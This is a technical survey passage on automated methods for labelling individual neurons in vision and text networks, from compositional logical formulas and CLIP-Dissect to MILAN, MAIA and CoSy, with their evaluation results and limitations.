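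To relate labels to performance, Mu and Andreas measured the whole model's accuracy on the inputs that activated each unit. A higher IoU went with higher accuracy in the image network (a correlation of 0.31) but lower accuracy in the text model (−0.60). Their explanation is that the image concepts are relevant to recognising scenes, while a rule about single words is too simple for judging what a sentence implies. A text unit that fits such a rule well is probably using a shortcut that often fails. A high IoU therefore does not mean that a unit is useful to the model.

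Mu and Andreas used some of the formulas to design misleading inputs, which they call "copy-paste" examples. One unit that contributed to the prediction "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue. When they coloured the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". Pasting a cradle into a street scene could change the prediction to "fire escape", though this depended on the cradle's size and position. In the text model, they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", and the model wrongly predicted that the sentence contradicted a premise about three women preparing a meal. These hand-picked cases show that a formula can suggest a change that misleads a model, but not how often such changes succeed. The blue water also misled several other networks, which they attribute to biases in the training data. They caution against treating the formulas as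 causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

### Better fit and better explanation

A rise in IoU is weak evidence that a longer formula explains more, because the search adds concepts in order to raise IoU. For unit 32, the single word "red" matches the authors' own summary, "red things". The ten-concept formula, which includes fire stations, boxing rings and telephone booths, has a higher IoU, but readers have to guess from it that colour is what matters. For unit 24, even the ten-concept formula includes "NOT church indoor" but nothing about beds, which the authors noticed among the images.

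Unit 473 in the text model is a more extreme case. Its IoU of 0.586 is the highest of the text units that Mu and Andreas display, yet they describe its function as unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis, which must be true of most pairs. If a unit is active on 60 percent of inputs, a label that fits every input has an IoU of 0.6.

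Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object to choosing and grading labels with the same measure. They propose grading labels by detection accuracy, a form of precision that takes the images containing what the label describes and measures the share in which the unit's mask overlaps it. In ResNet-18, three-concept formulas scored higher than single concepts on IoU for 99.8 percent of units, but on detection accuracy for only 43 percent. Results were similar for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, but in AlexNet formulas scored higher on detection accuracy for 61 percent of units. As formulas grew from one concept to ten, average IoU generally rose and average detection accuracy generally fell.

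Detection accuracy has the opposite bias. It is a form of precision, so it favours narrow labels. Suppose a unit responds to 90 percent of cat faces and 70 percent of cars, and no image contains both. The detection accuracy of "cat face OR car" is between 70 and 90 percent, so it scores lower than "cat face" even though it describes the unit more completely. When adding concepts lowers detection accuracy, the added concepts may be wrong, or the unit may just respond to them less reliably.

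Makinwa and colleagues got more useful results when they kept IoU for building formulas and used detection accuracy only to decide when to stop. The search then labelled 245 of the 512 units with a single concept. They inspected these units and judged that the concept summed up the longer formula in 179 cases. In the other 66, the search had failed to find an addition that raised detection accuracy.

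La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco measured recall and precision separately, pixel by pixel, in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Going from one concept to three raised the mean IoU in ResNet-18 from 0.05 to 0.08, but mean recall only from 0.14 to 0.15 and mean precision from 0.15 to 0.18. IoU can rise more than either because it is low whenever one of the two is low. A single concept is often much too broad or much too narrow, and a formula can balance the two. But on average the three-concept formulas still missed about 85 percent of the area where a unit was most active, so they did little to fix labels that cover only part of what a unit does.

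Some terms in a formula may also reflect chance patterns in the probing dataset, since formulas are both chosen and scored on the same images. The resampling test that Yan and colleagues applied to Network Dissection works with any labelling method, so a researcher could rerun the search on random resamples of the images and check how often a term such as "NOT railing" reappears.

### Labels for weaker activations

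For images, formulas still described only the top 0.5 percent of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco extended them to the rest with Clustered Compositional Explanations. This method sorts a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values. It then gives the unit five labels by searching, for each range, for the formula of up to three concepts that best matches the pixels whose activations fall in that range.

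Five searches per unit would have been slow, as one took more than an hour. Estimating the highest IoU that each candidate could have, from the size and outer bounds of its concepts, cut the time per search to under two minutes. The program computed the exact IoU only for candidates that might still score highest. This reduced the number of exact computations per unit from about 40,000 to 129 on average, and beam search still returned the same formula.

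The table gives the averages for ResNet-18. The last column comes from a sample of 128 units.

| Activation range | IoU | Recall | Precision | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |

The lowest range has the best scores but the least informative labels. Most are lists of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few recur across units. Running the method on untrained networks, whose units have learned nothing, produced labels of this kind in every range. The paper calls them default labels because the search returns them when activations are effectively random. An IoU of 0.27 in the lowest range therefore does not show that a label is good, and scores from different ranges are not comparable.

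Above the lowest activation ranges, labels often became more specific as activation rose. Weaker activations matched general concepts such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones matched particular objects. Weaker activations often lay around the object that activated the unit most. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Unit 368 had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

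The authors judged about 85 percent of units polysemantic over the full range of activations, compared with the 31 percent that Mu and Andreas found for the highest activations. Their test was stricter, because a unit counted as having a single meaning only if its labels for all five activation ranges were related. They describe the judgement as subjective.

The lower activation ranges also affect the network's predictions. Masking one range at a time changed the prediction in 9.7 percent of cases for the lowest range and in 11.6 to 13.8 percent for the others. Masking only the top 0.5 percent of activations changed 12.9 percent of predictions. The strongest activations therefore have a large effect for their number, but a label that describes only them leaves out much of what affects the output.

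*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) kept logical formulas but replaced IoU with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen input matching the label activates the unit more than a randomly chosen input that does not match. AUC uses every activation and needs no cut-off or division into ranges. But a unit can have a high AUC for a rare concept and still be active mostly on other things, as AlexNet's Monarch butterfly unit was.

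### The best possible formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards concepts that score poorly at first, even if they would work well in combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents an algorithm that always finds the best formula. For every unfinished formula, it calculates an upper and a lower limit on the IoU that any extension could reach. It drops a formula when its upper limit is below the best lower limit found so far, and continues until no remaining candidate could do better.

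The limits are tight enough to be useful because the algorithm computes each operator's effect directly from counts for pixels that belong to exactly one concept, and uses estimates only for pixels that belong to several. The search took about 96 minutes per unit with Broden's overlapping concepts, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. Trying every formula would have taken about 400 million hours. The guarantee covers formulas of up to three different concepts, chained from left to right with OR, AND and AND NOT.

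Beam search returned a suboptimal formula for 9 percent of units in ResNet-18, 23 percent in AlexNet and 39 percent in DenseNet-161. For these units, the optimal formula raised the mean IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. Even the best formula of three concepts fits most units poorly, so the search method was not the main reason for low scores.

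A label's meaning could change even when its score changed little or not at all. One unit's formula went from "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, to "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040, so sinks no longer had to be white. Another unit's beam-search label was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so it cannot be used to test this. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but excludes only flowers in dining rooms, which the dataset does contain.

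### Masks from a segmentation model

Even the best formula can contain only concepts that somebody has annotated, a limit that Mu and Andreas had acknowledged. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) addressed it with an open-vocabulary segmentation model. This model can mark the regions of a picture that match words it was never specifically trained to find, which the fixed-list model that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 could not do. The user writes a list of concepts, the model produces the masks, and the program searches for formulas in five activation ranges as before.

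On ADE20K, where human masks exist for comparison, the new masks gave similar scores for a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. In the highest activation range, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human ones. Each set of labels was scored against its own masks, so the higher score does not show that the model's masks are more accurate. The labels agreed less well than the scores. From the lowest range to the highest, the two methods shared 86, 91, 82, 70 and 56 percent of their labels, so they differed most in the highest range, where labels are most specific. Some differences were only in wording, such as "CD player" and "video player". Others came from segmentation errors, such as marking vertical tanks as arcade machines.

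The method is more useful where no suitable human masks exist. La Rosa and Gilpin tested it on a ResNet-50 trained only to tell bird species apart. Probing this network with ADE20K's human masks gave some units the labels "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (0.22). The method, given bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts, produced labels that described birds. Their mean IoU in the highest range was 0.077, compared with 0.052 for the ADE20K labels.

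In one study, 100 participants rated the relevance of the bird network's labels from 1 to 5. The average was 4.30 for the open-vocabulary labels, 2.59 for labels from a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary, and 1.51 for the ADE20K labels. The segmentation model's labels scored higher than the open-vocabulary labels on whether the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions (3.83 against 3.32), but they included general words such as "bird", which are hard to mark as wrong for a picture of a bird.

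Users can also correct the list of concepts after seeing the results. The label for one unit in the scene network combined "trade name", "brand name" and similar terms, because ADE20K has no concept for a shop window. Adding the missing concepts produced a label with a higher IoU. But the segmentation model gives each pixel the most likely concept from the list, so the masks, and therefore the labels, depend on which alternatives the user included. A user could now add "vertical rails" to the list, although La Rosa and Gilpin note that segmentation models still handle visual patterns poorly.

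## 2022 to 2024: Captions and open vocabularies for vision units

Every method described so far takes its labels from a list. Users can add to the list, but only concepts they have thought of, and some units can only be described with a phrase. One unit in a scene classifier, for example, responds to patches of grass near animals but not to grass alone. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, which labels such units in ordinary English. They collected people's descriptions of what thousands of units respond to and trained a model to write similar ones.

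### How MILAN writes a label

Existing image captions were no use as training data because each describes a single whole scene, while a unit's label has to describe what certain regions of many pictures have in common. Hernandez and colleagues therefore took about 20,000 units from seven vision networks, including classifiers, image generators and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. For each unit, they found the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where its activation was in the top 1 percent.

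For each unit, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then each summarised the highlighted regions in one sentence. They were told that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things. Their 60,000 descriptions make up the MILANNOTATIONS dataset.

MILAN labels a new unit in five steps:

1. It finds the unit's 15 top-activating images and marks the active regions in the same way. Call this set of regions E.
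2. A captioning model, trained on the human descriptions, estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who saw these regions would write the description d.
3. A beam search collects 50 descriptions that the captioning model considers probable.
4. A language model, trained only on the text of the descriptions, estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any unit at all.
5. The program picks the description with the highest weighted pointwise mutual information, which is log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

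Step 5 favours descriptions that fit this unit better than they fit units in general. Suppose a unit responds to dog noses. Many people would write "animals", but they would also write that for many other units. The table gives invented probabilities for two descriptions and their scores (in natural logarithms) for three values of λ.

| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 1 |
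|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.06 | 0.02 | −2.81 | −2.03 | 1.10 |
| dog noses | 0.04 | 0.0001 | −3.22 | −1.38 | 5.99 |

With λ = 0, the score depends only on the captioning model, and "animals" scores highest. With λ = 0.2, subtracting λ log p(d) adds 0.78 to the score of "animals" and 1.84 to that of "dog noses", so the more specific phrase scores highest.

The value of λ sets how much worse a rare phrase can fit than a common one and still be chosen. Here "dog noses" is chosen over "animals" if its p(d | E) is more than (0.0001 / 0.02)^λ times that of "animals". This threshold is 35 percent at λ = 0.2 but only 0.5 percent at λ = 1, where almost any rare phrase would beat a common one. Hernandez and colleagues chose a low λ because the full subtraction also produced clumsy English by penalising common words such as "the".

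### Agreement with human descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN by training it on all the networks except one and comparing its labels for the one left out with the human descriptions. They measured the similarity with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts in context. The last column of the table shows how well people agreed with one another about the same units.

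| Network and training data | Logical formulas | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone (λ = 0) | MILAN | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

Formulas scored below Network Dissection even though they were designed to improve on it. Hernandez and colleagues point out that they ran Network Dissection with segmentation models that cover many concepts, but took the concepts for the formulas from a fixed dataset with a smaller vocabulary. The search also tended to return complex formulas, which lowered precision. BERTScore may also explain some of the gap, because the workers wrote phrases rather than strings of ANDs and ORs.

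MILAN's labels matched the human descriptions more closely than those descriptions matched one another, but this doesn't mean that MILAN described the units better. Across the tests on new units, its labels averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the human ones, and used about 1,000 different words instead of 4,600. Short, common phrases are more likely to match when the reference descriptions differ. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) gave every unit in the dataset the same label, "depictions", and it matched the human descriptions better than the labels from any method did. They attribute this to noise and disagreement among the workers, and conclude that the dataset is too unreliable to serve as ground truth.

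Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether MILAN could label units in kinds of network it had not been trained on. When the training and test units came from the same network, BERTScores ranged from 0.28 to 0.52. Training on AlexNet and testing on ResNet-152 gave 0.28, and the reverse gave 0.35. Training on convolutional networks and testing on the vision transformer gave 0.34. Transfer from classifiers to image generators scored higher (0.34) than transfer from generators to classifiers (0.27). Hernandez and colleagues describe these results as a sanity check, not as evidence that the labels are useful.

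Some of MILAN's labels were wrong. It called brass instruments "noodle dishes". Its training examples had not covered sea life, and it labelled a sea life unit "similar color patterns". It labelled a unit that responded to crowds "athletes", which described the surroundings rather than the highlighted regions. MILAN could also miss part of what a polysemantic unit responded to. Its label for a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

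### Using the labels

Hernandez and colleagues argue that a labelling method should be judged by whether people can use its labels. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on 10 kinds of object, with the correct name written in the corner of half the training pictures. They tested it on pictures with a random, usually wrong, name in the corner. Its accuracy was 58.8 percent, compared with 69.9 percent on pictures without misleading text.

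MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points. Deleting units chosen in the same way but without regard to their labels raised it by less than one point, so the labels helped locate the fault. However, the labels only had to be roughly right, since any mention of text was enough.

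In another experiment, they used MILAN's labels to look for face detectors in classifiers trained on photographs in which faces had been blurred to protect privacy. They found 142 units that responded to unblurred faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on ordinary photographs. Some responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces. They inspected only units whose labels mentioned a face or part of one, so they would have missed any face unit that MILAN had mislabelled.

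### Matching units to words with CLIP

MILAN depends on 60,000 human descriptions, and its labels are less reliable for things those descriptions do not cover. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, did without both human descriptions and outlined images. They relied on CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors, and that learned from pairs of images and captions to give matching pairs similar vectors. Their method has three steps:

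1. CLIP compares every image in the probing dataset with every word on a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The program records the unit's average activation on each image.
3. It picks the word that best matches the images on which the unit is most active.

CLIP-Dissect still takes its words from a list, but a user can extend the list by editing a text file, and the images need no annotation. It labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under 4 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than 4 hours for Network Dissection.

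In step 3, the score of a word t is

Σ log(1 − mᵢ(1 − p(t | xᵢ))) − λ log p(t),

where p(t | xᵢ) is the probability CLIP gives to the word for image xᵢ, and p(t) measures how well the word fits the layer's units on average. The number mᵢ says how surely the image counts as an example of what the unit responds to. It falls from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. An image with mᵢ = 0 adds log 1 = 0 to the sum, so CLIP-Dissect still relies on top-activating images, though it uses 100 of them instead of 15.

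Keeping mᵢ below 1 limits how much a single mismatched image can lower a word's score. If the hundredth image does not show the word at all, it lowers the score by at most 3.5 (−log 0.03). With mᵢ = 1, the penalty would have no limit, and one odd image could rule out a word that fits the other 99.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on output units, where the correct label is the name of the class the unit stands for. With the 1,000 class names as candidate labels and ImageNet photographs as probe images, CLIP-Dissect chose the correct name for 95.0 percent of a ResNet-50's output units. With a simpler score, the cosine similarity between the unit's activations and CLIP's values for each word, the figure was only 15.9 percent. Hidden units, which are the ones people need labels for, can't be tested this way because their correct labels aren't known.

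CLIP-Dissect's accuracy still depended heavily on the probing dataset. With the same units and class names, it was 70.5 percent on Broden and 46.2 percent on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures. But the method could sometimes label a unit correctly even when its concept was missing from the images. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled 46 of 118 dog-breed units and 22 of 59 bird-species units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection cannot do this, because a concept that appears in no image has an IoU of 0.

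CLIP-Dissect does not take into account where in an image a unit is active, so it can name an object that usually has a pattern instead of the pattern itself. It labelled a unit that probably detects stripes "zebra" and one that probably detects blue "underwater". The labels generally matched images from the top 0.1 percent of a unit's activations, but images from the top 1 or 5 percent were often only loosely related to the label.

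Crowd workers who saw the 10 images that most activated each unit rated the labels 3.57 out of 5 on average. In a smaller check, words picked at random from the list averaged 2.61, so a middling rating in such a study is weak evidence that a label fits.

### Merging captions with a language model

Bai and colleagues' Describe-and-Dissect combines MILAN's free wording with CLIP-Dissect's use of ready-made models, and it doesn't require training a model on descriptions of units. It first adds crops of the most active regions to the probing dataset, so that small details can appear as separate images. BLIP, an off-the-shelf captioning model, then captions each top-activating image. GPT-3.5 Turbo uses the captions to propose five labels for what most of the images have in common.

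To choose among the five labels, the program has an image generator draw 10 pictures for each and measures how strongly each picture activates the unit. Testing on new images can expose a label that fits the top-activating images only by coincidence. But the final score also depends on how similar the generated pictures are to the original top-activating images, so those images still influence the choice. The test raised the average human rating slightly, from 3.84 to 3.97.

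In a crowd study of ResNet-50, workers gave Describe-and-Dissect's labels an average rating of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, 3.21 for MILAN and 3.14 for Network Dissection. They picked Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best of the four for 51 percent of units. But they judged the labels against 10 top-activating images that Describe-and-Dissect had selected, so the ratings, like those in earlier crowd studies, measure only recall on a unit's strongest activations.

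Bai and colleagues also used the method on a network trained to recognise types of land in satellite images. In its last block of layers, 42 percent of units had labels related to fishing. Removing these units did not change the accuracy for any land type, and the average stayed at 95.26 percent. Removing the 30 percent of units labelled pink or purple lowered the average to 24.33 percent.

Bai and colleagues conclude that the fishing units are irrelevant to the task. The label may have come from the probing dataset, which mixed satellite images with ordinary photographs from ImageNet and Broden. If these units hardly respond to satellite images, their top-activating images would be photographs unlike anything the network saw in training. "Fishing" could then accurately describe those photographs without describing anything the network does in its task.

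### Weighted sums over the whole activation range

All three of these methods describe a unit's strongest activations. To measure how much this leaves out, Oikarinen and Weng switched off each unit of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. The 15 images that MILAN would use accounted for 0.26 percent of a unit's total effect, and the 100 that CLIP-Dissect would use accounted for 1.5 percent. Each of those images had several times the effect of an average one, but even the top 10 percent of images accounted for only 31 percent of the total.

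Their alternative, Linear Explanations, does not start from top-activating images. It describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and chooses the concepts and weights to predict the unit's activation on every image:

1. For each image and concept, the program needs the probability that the concept is present. This comes either from the dataset's own labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but better suited to images that contain several concepts at once.
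2. A regression that favours small numbers of concepts finds weights that best predict the unit's average activation on each image.
3. The program builds the final label one concept at a time. It stops at ten, or when another concept would raise the correlation between predicted and true activations by less than 0.02.

The labels for ResNet-50 had between four and five concepts on average. One unit's label began with snowmobile, ski and sled, and also included dog-like animals. Snow scenes activated the unit most strongly, and dogs activated it more weakly. The labels from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect did not include dogs.

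Unlike a logical formula, a weighted sum can show that a unit responds more to one thing than to another, but it cannot easily represent a response to a combination. For a unit that responds to "grass near animals", the sum would give grass and animals separate weights, and so would wrongly predict some activation for an empty lawn.

Oikarinen and Weng scored the labels by simulation, a test first used in 2023 on neurons in language models. A simulator uses the label to predict the unit's activations on new images, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The simulator was a second SigLIP model, larger than the one used to help write the labels. They kept a fifth of the images for this test, so no label could score well just by fitting chance patterns in the images used to build it.

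| Network and training data | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations (dataset labels) | Linear Explanations (SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | – | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The comparison favours Linear Explanations because its labels combine several concepts, with weights tuned to predict activations, while the other methods give each unit one label. Using related models to write and test the labels also raised its score. With a CLIP model as the simulator, the SigLIP version's score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.17.

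A stricter test replaced the unit's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's output changed. A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than always using the unit's average activation, and 1 means they were perfect. The best Linear Explanations averaged 0.07, and no other method exceeded about 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng think better simulators and labels would help, but that much of the difficulty comes from neurons that have no simple description.

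### An agent that runs experiments

Researchers who study a unit by hand look at its top-activating images and then test it on others. If the top images all show men in ties, they might try a picture of a tie on a hanger, or remove the tie from one of the originals. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, a program that does this kind of work. MAIA consists of a vision-language model, which can read both text and images, and a set of tools that the model uses by writing code. The tools fetch top-activating images, generate or edit pictures, and measure the unit's activation on them.

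MAIA starts with a question, such as what a given unit responds to. It forms a hypothesis, tests it on new pictures, and revises it based on the activations. The project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, explains why MAIA's developers moved on from MILAN, which some of them had built. According to the page, methods like MILAN produce a hypothesis in one go without testing it causally, describe a unit's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, and often have low precision.

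The experiments can help most with precision. If the unit does not respond to a tie on a hanger, the label "ties" is too broad, and MAIA can narrow it. Finding everything else the unit responds to is harder, because MAIA has to propose an image before it can test it. Its first ideas usually come from the images that activate the unit most strongly. In *AnyBottle* (2026), which used MAIA to label visual concepts, the agent received such images before its first experiment and had to give its answer after 25 rounds. It could test weaker responses, but the procedure did not require it to look at a sample of them.

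MAIA's design lets users replace its vision-language model. The first version used GPT-4 with vision. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that can use newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The successor can also build on variables from earlier experiments, whereas the original had to write each experiment as a separate function.

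### Scoring labels with generated images

By 2024, each new method had done well on a different test. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, proposed a common test that works for any label an image generator can illustrate. It doesn't use the unit's top-activating images at all:

1. An image generator draws a set of pictures from the label.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the program records the unit's average activation on each.
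3. The program computes the AUC, which here is the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control photograph. A score of 0.5 is what chance would give.

CoSy also reports the difference between the unit's mean activation on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of its activation on the control photographs. This score measures how much more strongly the generated pictures activate the unit, while AUC only measures how often they activate it more strongly than the control photographs do.

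Kopf and colleagues first checked the test on output units of four ImageNet classifiers. The correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random class names. They then compared MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, the 2023 method that chooses labels by AUC on annotated images. The table gives the average AUC for 50 units near the end of each network.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
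|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT had the highest or joint highest AUC on five of the six networks, but it also chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect was ahead on all four convolutional networks when methods were scored by the difference in mean activation. The two methods were close enough that their ranking depended on the score used.

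MILAN was close to chance on most of the networks. It often produced labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", which an image generator struggles to draw. Kopf and colleagues accept that this probably explains much of the low score, but argue that a label should be understandable enough to illustrate. Their objection is fair for "nothing" but weaker for "white areas", which could be exactly what an early unit detects. Scores for all methods fell in the earlier layers of ResNet-18, where units tend to respond to such simple patterns. As with INVERT, a high AUC doesn't show what else activates the unit.

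### A crowd study over all inputs

CoSy's comparison did not include Describe-and-Dissect, Linear Explanations or MAIA. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared all three with earlier methods on two vision networks. Like earlier studies, they asked crowd workers whether a label described an image, but they drew the images from the whole probing dataset. This let them estimate the correlation between the workers' answers and the unit's activations, instead of measuring only recall.

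Showing every image to three workers would have cost about $600 for a single label. Most of that money would have been spent on images that neither match the label nor activate the unit. The study instead sampled more often the images where the activation and a SigLIP model's estimate of the concept were both far from average, and reweighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. This gave similar accuracy with about one thirtieth as many images.

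The workers also gave the wrong answer about 13 percent of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images and one worker checks each image, the workers would correctly mark about 43 images and wrongly mark about 6,500. The study therefore combined several workers' answers using Bayes' rule, starting from either the assumption that most concepts are rare or SigLIP's estimate for the image. Together, the two changes cut the cost of the whole comparison from $108,000 to $720.

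Linear Explanations scored best overall, ahead of Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, even though those two use far more capable language models. The measure favours methods that fit their labels to activations on all images, but it also tests a label more fully than ratings of top-activating images do.

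## Units of text models before GPT-4, 2015 to 2022

Language researchers began labelling units two years before Network Dissection, using their own methods. In a text model, a researcher can colour a passage by a unit's activation to see where the unit responds. Deciding what should count as a concept is harder, because a unit might respond to a word, a grammatical role, the mood of a paragraph or the position in a line.

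### Cells found by eye

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, studied LSTMs, networks that read a text in order and carry information forward in memory cells. They trained these networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or the Linux kernel's source code. They coloured passages by the value of a single cell, from −1 (red) to +1 (blue), and looked for cells with an obvious pattern.

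One cell's value started high on each line and fell slowly until the line break, so it showed how long the line had become. Other cells were active inside quotation marks, inside comments in the code, or inside the brackets after "if". Training could only adjust the network for connections spanning up to 100 characters, but the quotation cell worked on quotations of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first developed on short quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

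Unlike a list of top-activating examples, coloured text shows where a unit is inactive as well as where it is active. A reader can see whether the quotation cell also responds outside quotations, but only in the passage shown. Nobody scored these labels. In the blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) estimated that about 5 percent of cells had learned something interpretable, and called many of the conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the network spreads its information over many cells.

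### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a larger LSTM, with 4,096 units, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative reviews by the units' activations at the end of each text, with a penalty that favoured using few units. One unit stood out in the classifier's weights. A cut-off on this unit alone classified 92.30 percent of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

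They also fixed the unit's value while the model was generating text. At +1 the model wrote positive reviews, and at −1 it wrote mostly negative ones, although some of these contained positive sentences. The unit's effects as well as its inputs therefore supported the label "sentiment", and few labels had both kinds of support at the time. But the accuracy figure only shows that the unit separates good reviews from bad ones, and other kinds of text might activate it for other reasons.

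In some later models, sentiment was spread across several units. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a direction for sentiment in GPT-2 small, which is a weighted combination of many values. Several neurons contribute to this direction, and one of them seems to respond to phrases such as "on the other hand" when they follow something negative. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a sentiment direction from three language models made a classifier less accurate at reading sentiment from their activations, by 37.2 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. Because the classifier had learned from unaltered activations, this shows that it relied on the direction, but does not show whether the models use the direction when they write.

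### Ranking neurons for linguistic properties

Radford and colleagues had found one unit for one property through a classifier's weights. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, made this a general procedure and applied it to LSTMs for translation and language modelling:

1. Standard software tags every word in 20,000 sentences, for example as a noun, a past-tense verb or the name of a month.
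2. The program records the activation of every neuron on every word.
3. A logistic regression learns to predict a word's tag from these activations.
4. For each tag, the program sorts the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. The neurons at the top that together hold a chosen share of the total weight, such as 25 percent, count as the neurons for that tag.

The regression minimises its prediction error plus two penalties, λ₁Σ|θ| and λ₂Σθ², where θ are the weights. The first penalty favours solutions with few neurons. On its own, it might keep one of two nearly identical neurons and drop the other, so the second penalty favours spreading the weight across correlated neurons.

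One neuron in the translation model was most active on the names of months, though "presidential" was also among its top ten words. Another had high positive activations on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative ones on past-tense verbs, so someone who looked only at its highest activations would have missed its response to the past tense. Information about months was concentrated in a couple of neurons, while information about nouns and verbs was spread over several dozen.

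Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking for English parts of speech by setting all but a tenth of the translation model's neurons to zero. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.5 percent to 69.8 percent when they kept the top tenth, and to 15.8 percent when they kept the bottom tenth. But when they retrained the classifier on each tenth, it reached 89.1 percent with the top and 80.6 percent with the bottom, so even the lowest-ranked neurons held much of the information. Giving each word its most common tag was 91.6 percent accurate, which suggests that these classifiers could score well by recognising words.

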